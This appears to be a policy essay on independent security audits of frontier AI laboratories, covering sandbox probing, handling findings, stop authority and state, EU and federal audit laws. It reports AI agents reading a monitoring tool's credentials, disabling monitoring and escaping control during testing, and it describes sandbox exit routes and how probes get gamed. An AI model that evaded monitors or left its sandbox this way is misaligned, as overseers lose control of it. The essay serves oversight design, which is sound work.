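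Automated checks also produce false alarms. If a program makes 10,000 checks a night and 0.1% of them fail for a harmless reason, such as a slow connection, staff will receive about ten false alarms a night. If a real fault appears once a month, only about one alarm in 300 will be real.

The program could repeat each failed check and alert someone only if it fails again. If the false alarms are independent, this reduces them to about one every 100 nights. But if each check has a 70% chance of catching a real fault, the chance that both catch it is 49%, and the mean delay rises from 22 to 37 hours. Repeating the check is worthwhile for most controls, but the laboratory should accept more false alarms when the fault would be a route out of a sandbox with a dangerous model in it.

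Engineers can also learn to satisfy the checks. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to pursue a measure instead of its underlying goal once the measure becomes a target. If a nightly probe always contacts the same 12 addresses, a team can get a perfect score by blocking those 12. Auditors should change the probes regularly, keep some of them secret and compare the results with unannounced manual tests. If the nightly probes almost always pass but the manual tests find an open route in one sandbox in ten, the auditor should stop relying on the nightly results.

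The audit program is also an attractive target. It needs access to many systems, so an attacker who takes it over might be able to move between otherwise unconnected sandboxes. OpenAI warns that capable models may attack security controls, and OpenAI's agents have already read the credentials of the company's monitoring tool. The audit program should have separate, short-lived credentials for each cluster and only the permissions its tests require, which don't include reading the weights or changing a firewall.

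Culture and judgment are the hardest things to check automatically. FedRAMP had accepted written statements about security staffing and budgets for less sensitive services, but for the second phase of its pilot it wanted automated evidence that security staff took part in common operations. A program can count the changes the security team reviewed, but it can't measure whether the team felt able to object or whether managers listened when it did.

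The same is true of the decision on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue. An automated check could have recorded that the alert went out and that someone answered it quickly, but an auditor would have to ask the staff why they thought it was safe to continue.

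## Acting on findings, and what the law requires

On June 27, OpenAI's responders understood what the agents were doing, but the evaluation continued. An audit can fail the same way if nobody has to act on a correct finding. Before the audit begins, the laboratory and the auditor should agree on how quickly staff must contain and repair each kind of fault, and on who can stop work in the meantime.

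### One finding from discovery to closure

Suppose a nightly probe gets a message out of sandbox 231 through a package server, on a cluster that runs dangerous-capability tests without filters. This invented record follows the finding until the auditor closes it:

| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:10 | The auditor's outside server receives the code word | Auditor's program |
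| Monday, 02:25 | The cluster loses its connection to the package server, and the capability tests pause | On-call engineer |
| Monday, 10:00 | The finding gets a "critical" rating and an owner, the head of infrastructure | Auditor and laboratory |
| Tuesday | A log search shows that the route was open for 19 days and that no agent used it | Security team, with the auditor checking the search |
| Thursday | Engineers correct the server's rules and report the fault as repaired | Head of infrastructure |
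| Friday | A retest finds six sandboxes, built from an old image, that can still get out | A tester who did not work on the repair |
| Next Tuesday | A second retest of all 800 sandboxes passes, and the capability tests resume | The same tester, then the head of security |
| Next Wednesday | A board committee receives the full history, including the failed retest | Auditor |
| 30 clean nights later | The finding is closed | Auditor |

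The auditor should base the rating on what the fault would let someone do and on whether anything else would stop them. The rating shouldn't depend on whether anyone has used the fault yet, since the laboratory in this example was lucky. The same open route would deserve a lower rating in a sandbox that holds only a small public model.

Containment and repair need separate deadlines. For a critical finding, an hour to contain the fault and a week to repair it seems reasonable. The interim restriction stays until the repair passes a retest, so researchers who want their cluster back have a reason to help. If the finding's owner needs more time, someone more senior should approve the extension. The owner has to be one person with the power to order the work. If the register lists only "the infrastructure team", every member can assume a colleague is dealing with it.

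Engineers tend to test a repair against the fault they had in mind. In the example, they fixed the server without knowing about the old image. An independent tester should repeat the original probe, try variations on it, look for the same fault on other systems and check that the repair hasn't broken a neighboring control.

Some faults aren't worth repairing. An executive can accept the risk in writing for a limited time, such as 90 days, but only the board committee should be able to accept a critical risk. The register should list accepted risks separately from repaired faults, so that the laboratory can't make unrepaired faults look resolved by signing forms. The board also needs to know how often repairs fail. If 10 of 40 repairs failed their first retest, directors should doubt managers' claims that other faults are fixed until someone has retested them.

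### Who can stop a run

The on-call engineer should be able to stop any training run or evaluation without asking a manager. Restarting one should require both a passed retest and the approval of the head of security. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a delay in stopping can harm people outside the laboratory, while a delayed restart mostly costs the laboratory money.

An engineer who stops a cluster by mistake may still worry about their job, because at $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $200,000 an hour. The laboratory should promise in writing not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith. The board committee should review both false alarms and the occasions when staff considered a stop and decided against it.

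Auditors should have the right to demand that a run be stopped over a critical finding. The on-call engineer would have to comply, and a manager who objects could appeal to the chair of the board committee while the run stays paused. Auditors should not have their own off switch, because they would then be operating a control that they also judge.

### Disputed findings and refused access

A laboratory may dispute the facts, the rating or the remedy. If it disputes the facts, both sides can watch the auditor repeat the test. If they disagree about the rating, the higher rating should apply until the board committee decides, because otherwise the laboratory could delay a repair by arguing. The laboratory can choose its own remedy as long as the result passes the retest.

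Refusing access is more serious. If a company withholds evidence that financial auditors need and can't get elsewhere, they cannot give a clean opinion, even if they can't prove that the company is hiding something. They qualify the opinion, decline to give one or resign. Courts can go further and presume that the evidence would have damaged the party that withheld it. Brundage and colleagues want this rule, called an adverse inference, to apply to unjustified refusals in AI audits.

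If a laboratory withholds a sandbox's traffic logs because they contain secret research, the auditor can offer to analyze them in the clean room. If the laboratory refuses that too, secrecy no longer explains the refusal, and the auditor should record the control as unproven. If the laboratory has a good reason to refuse, such as a court order, the auditor should narrow the conclusion and infer nothing from the refusal.

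An unproven control should have the same consequences as a failed one. The laboratory should run no dangerous-capability tests in that sandbox until it provides evidence that the control works. If the consequences were milder for an unproven control, a laboratory that knew its logs looked bad would do better by refusing to share them.

### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, when its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California and New York already had similar transparency and reporting duties but did not require an annual audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois act covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose group had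 revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and address risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. The audit therefore covers the development environment. But the Act sets no minimum level of security, so a company with a vague framework could comply even if its sandboxes had a route to the internet.

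The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it can insist that the auditor read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention live tests or staff interviews, so an auditor who wants to run nightly probes should put them in the contract. The access rule is in the section whose requirements the auditor checks, so a company that withheld necessary material would arguably violate that section, and the auditor would have to report it.

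Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. It is unclear whether "financial interest" includes a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic.

The auditor's report must describe material deviations, assess internal controls in detail and explain the audit methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the company can redact that version too, so officials may see no more than the public does. The Act does not require the company to show the report to its board.

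The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit or ignoring the framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so the first penalty could cost a company less than the audit. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent for companies this large.

Two gaps in the Act matter for security audits:

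- Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but stolen weights count under the provision on theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result. An auditor could discover that an intruder had copied a model, and the company might not have to tell the state.
- Companies cannot retaliate against safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to managers and certain colleagues. Outside auditors are not on that list, so the Act might not have helped the OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs over conversations with outside assessors, even if their account is right.

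### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a similar framework. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the security of unreleased weights, internal use and the role of third-party assessors among the subjects the framework must address. A company therefore has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to commission an audit. According to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), the law names no security standard, and companies will probably look to NIST and ISO for guidance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

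New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two more laws, which regulate auditors rather than laboratories. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 1, 2028, how it will recognize "independent verification organizations". The agency must also write procedures for suspending organizations that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or fail to protect their own systems, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to hire these organizations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows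 that as late as June, the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law replaces the commission with working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

AB 1405 is stricter about who can do the work. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors can sell or conduct the audits it covers, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also shows that an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

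Illinois companies will need their first auditors in 2028, a year before California's register has to open, so those auditors may start work before any state has checked their qualifications.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, that would be €600 million, 200 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

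Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under its chapter on safety and security, they set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and protect unreleased weights to meet that goal. The chapter lists outside security reviews as one way to check these protections, but does not require a yearly independent audit. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office.

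The Commission can demand documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. In 2026 it also made requests about security practices. Written answers to such requests are weak evidence until someone tests them. The Act may not cover a model that a company only ever uses internally, because these duties concern models that a company places on the EU market.

### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

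On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it therefore mainly risks its reputation and its relationship with the White House.

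Congress is considering a binding alternative, the FRONTIER Act. The bill, introduced on July 23, includes independent audits, incident reporting and requirements that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As of September 17, it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and one sponsor hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The office of Lori Trahan, another sponsor, told Saxena that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It could therefore end Illinois's audits before the first one takes place, possibly replacing them with federal audits.

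Under the bill, the government would license competing verification organizations and could revoke their licenses. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. An audit law without such powers would let the laboratory decide whether to impose the interim restriction, the most urgent step in the sandbox example.

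| Instrument | Outside audit | Who sees the result | Inside the development environment | At release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Public and state, with redactions | Yes: unreleased weights and internal use | Transparency report |
| California SB 53 | None | No audit report | Yes, through the company's own framework | Transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act | None | No audit report | Yes, on a similar template | Similar disclosures |
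| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Law sets no rule for audit results | Possible, but the criteria for auditors concern systems "in operation" | Yes, if the company chooses |
| California AB 1405 | None of its own; registers auditors from 2029 | The audited company | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit |
| EU AI Act and Code | No yearly audit | AI Office receives reports from signatories | Yes, for covered models and their infrastructure | Yes |
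| White House Accord | Promised, unenforceable | Unclear | Internal controls, but no clear duty to test clusters | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, if it passes | Depends on the final text | Probably, through risk-management plans | Published model information |

All of these instruments apply to more than released models, though the state laws require transparency reports only when a company releases a model. Only Illinois has enacted a requirement for a yearly outside audit that covers the development environment.

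### California's suit and the FTC investigation

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its testing practices. OpenAI has itself reported much of what happened, including the Hugging Face attack and cases in which internal agents disabled monitoring. But the state's case also depends on its claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, that it misled the public about safety, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

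California is suing under its law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. It also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) clarifies the attorney general's reference to "80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims.

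OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost each defendant only $200,000, so the court order would matter far more than the penalties. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement.

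An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation does not mean that any of them broke the law.

These cases could make laboratories more cautious about audits. An unrepaired critical finding would help a prosecutor show that a company knew about a danger, so its lawyers may prefer a vague report or no audit. SB 813 partly addresses this by letting a court consider an audit that followed a recognized standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case. A company that found a fault and repaired it promptly could use the record in its defense.

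### Should audits be mandatory?

The main argument for a mandate is that without one, a laboratory can choose the auditor, the subject, the length of the visit and what the public reads, as the arrangements of 2026 showed. It can also choose to have no audit. A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them may be worse off than a competitor that does neither. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out fits this argument quite well, because outsiders know so much about its failures partly from its own reports.

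A mandate can also require that evidence be created before anything goes wrong. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. OpenAI now supports a federal requirement for independent audits, though not the whole FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably won't do enough unless the government steps in.

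The shortage of qualified auditors is a better reason to begin with a narrow audit of sandboxes, weights and monitoring than to require no audit. If every laboratory has to hire auditors by the same date, some will get teams that can read a policy but can't test a sandbox. But these laws apply to few companies. If ten developers each need eight auditors for six months a year, the total is 40 full-time people, and training that many by 2028 is difficult but feasible.

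Another objection is that auditors would collect the secrets of several laboratories in one place. An attacker could steal both research ideas and a list of each laboratory's unrepaired weaknesses. Auditors can reduce this risk by leaving files on the laboratory's premises, which Illinois lets companies require, and by using separate teams for competing clients, but they can't eliminate it because people remember what they have read.

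Critics also worry about compliance theatre, in which a company produces paperwork that satisfies the law but leaves its security unchanged. This seems the strongest objection to the Illinois law, because the company writes the framework that the auditor checks. The auditor has to describe material deviations and assess internal controls in detail, but the company could weaken its framework to make the audit easier, as long as it published and justified any material change. A law that requires outside audits therefore also needs to set minimum tests, such as trying to reach the internet from a random sample of sandboxes.

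### Checking the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Such a body could repeat some of the tests from a few completed audits each year and compare the results. Auditors would then have a reason to be thorough even when their client would prefer a quick and favorable report.

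This matters most if verifiers compete for clients, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Competition may produce better methods, but it also lets a laboratory look for the most lenient firm. The threat of losing a license only helps if someone notices bad audits. Waiting for a disaster would be too slow, because a careless auditor may work for years before an attacker finds what it missed. The overseer would need staff from the same small pool of experts, so it would probably have to start with a handful of inspections a year.

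Brundage and colleagues also want targeted legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. For example, an auditor who accidentally interrupts a training run while probing a package server shouldn't face a ruinous lawsuit. Auditors would have to follow established practice to qualify, so negligent ones would remain liable.

### Insurance and government contracts

Insurers and government buyers can encourage audits before the law requires them. Suppose an insurer estimates that a laboratory has a 2% chance each year of a security failure that would cost the insurer $500 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the measures confirmed by a good audit halve that chance, the insurer could reduce the premium by up to $5 million a year, which might pay for a thorough audit.

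The calculation leaves out any harm above the policy's limit. If a failure could do $10 billion of damage, a $500 million policy gives the insurer no reason to care about the other $9.5 billion. Insurers also need to know which AI risks their policies cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude such risks, and to require laboratories that sell to the state to have explicit AI coverage.

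They also want governments to make audits a condition of their contracts, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defense. A laboratory can avoid the audit by giving up the contract, so the condition works best when the government is a valuable customer. The contract should name the training clusters, weight storage and evaluation sandboxes that the auditor has to test. If it requires only "an independent security audit", the laboratory can send the SOC 2 report it already has for its commercial products.
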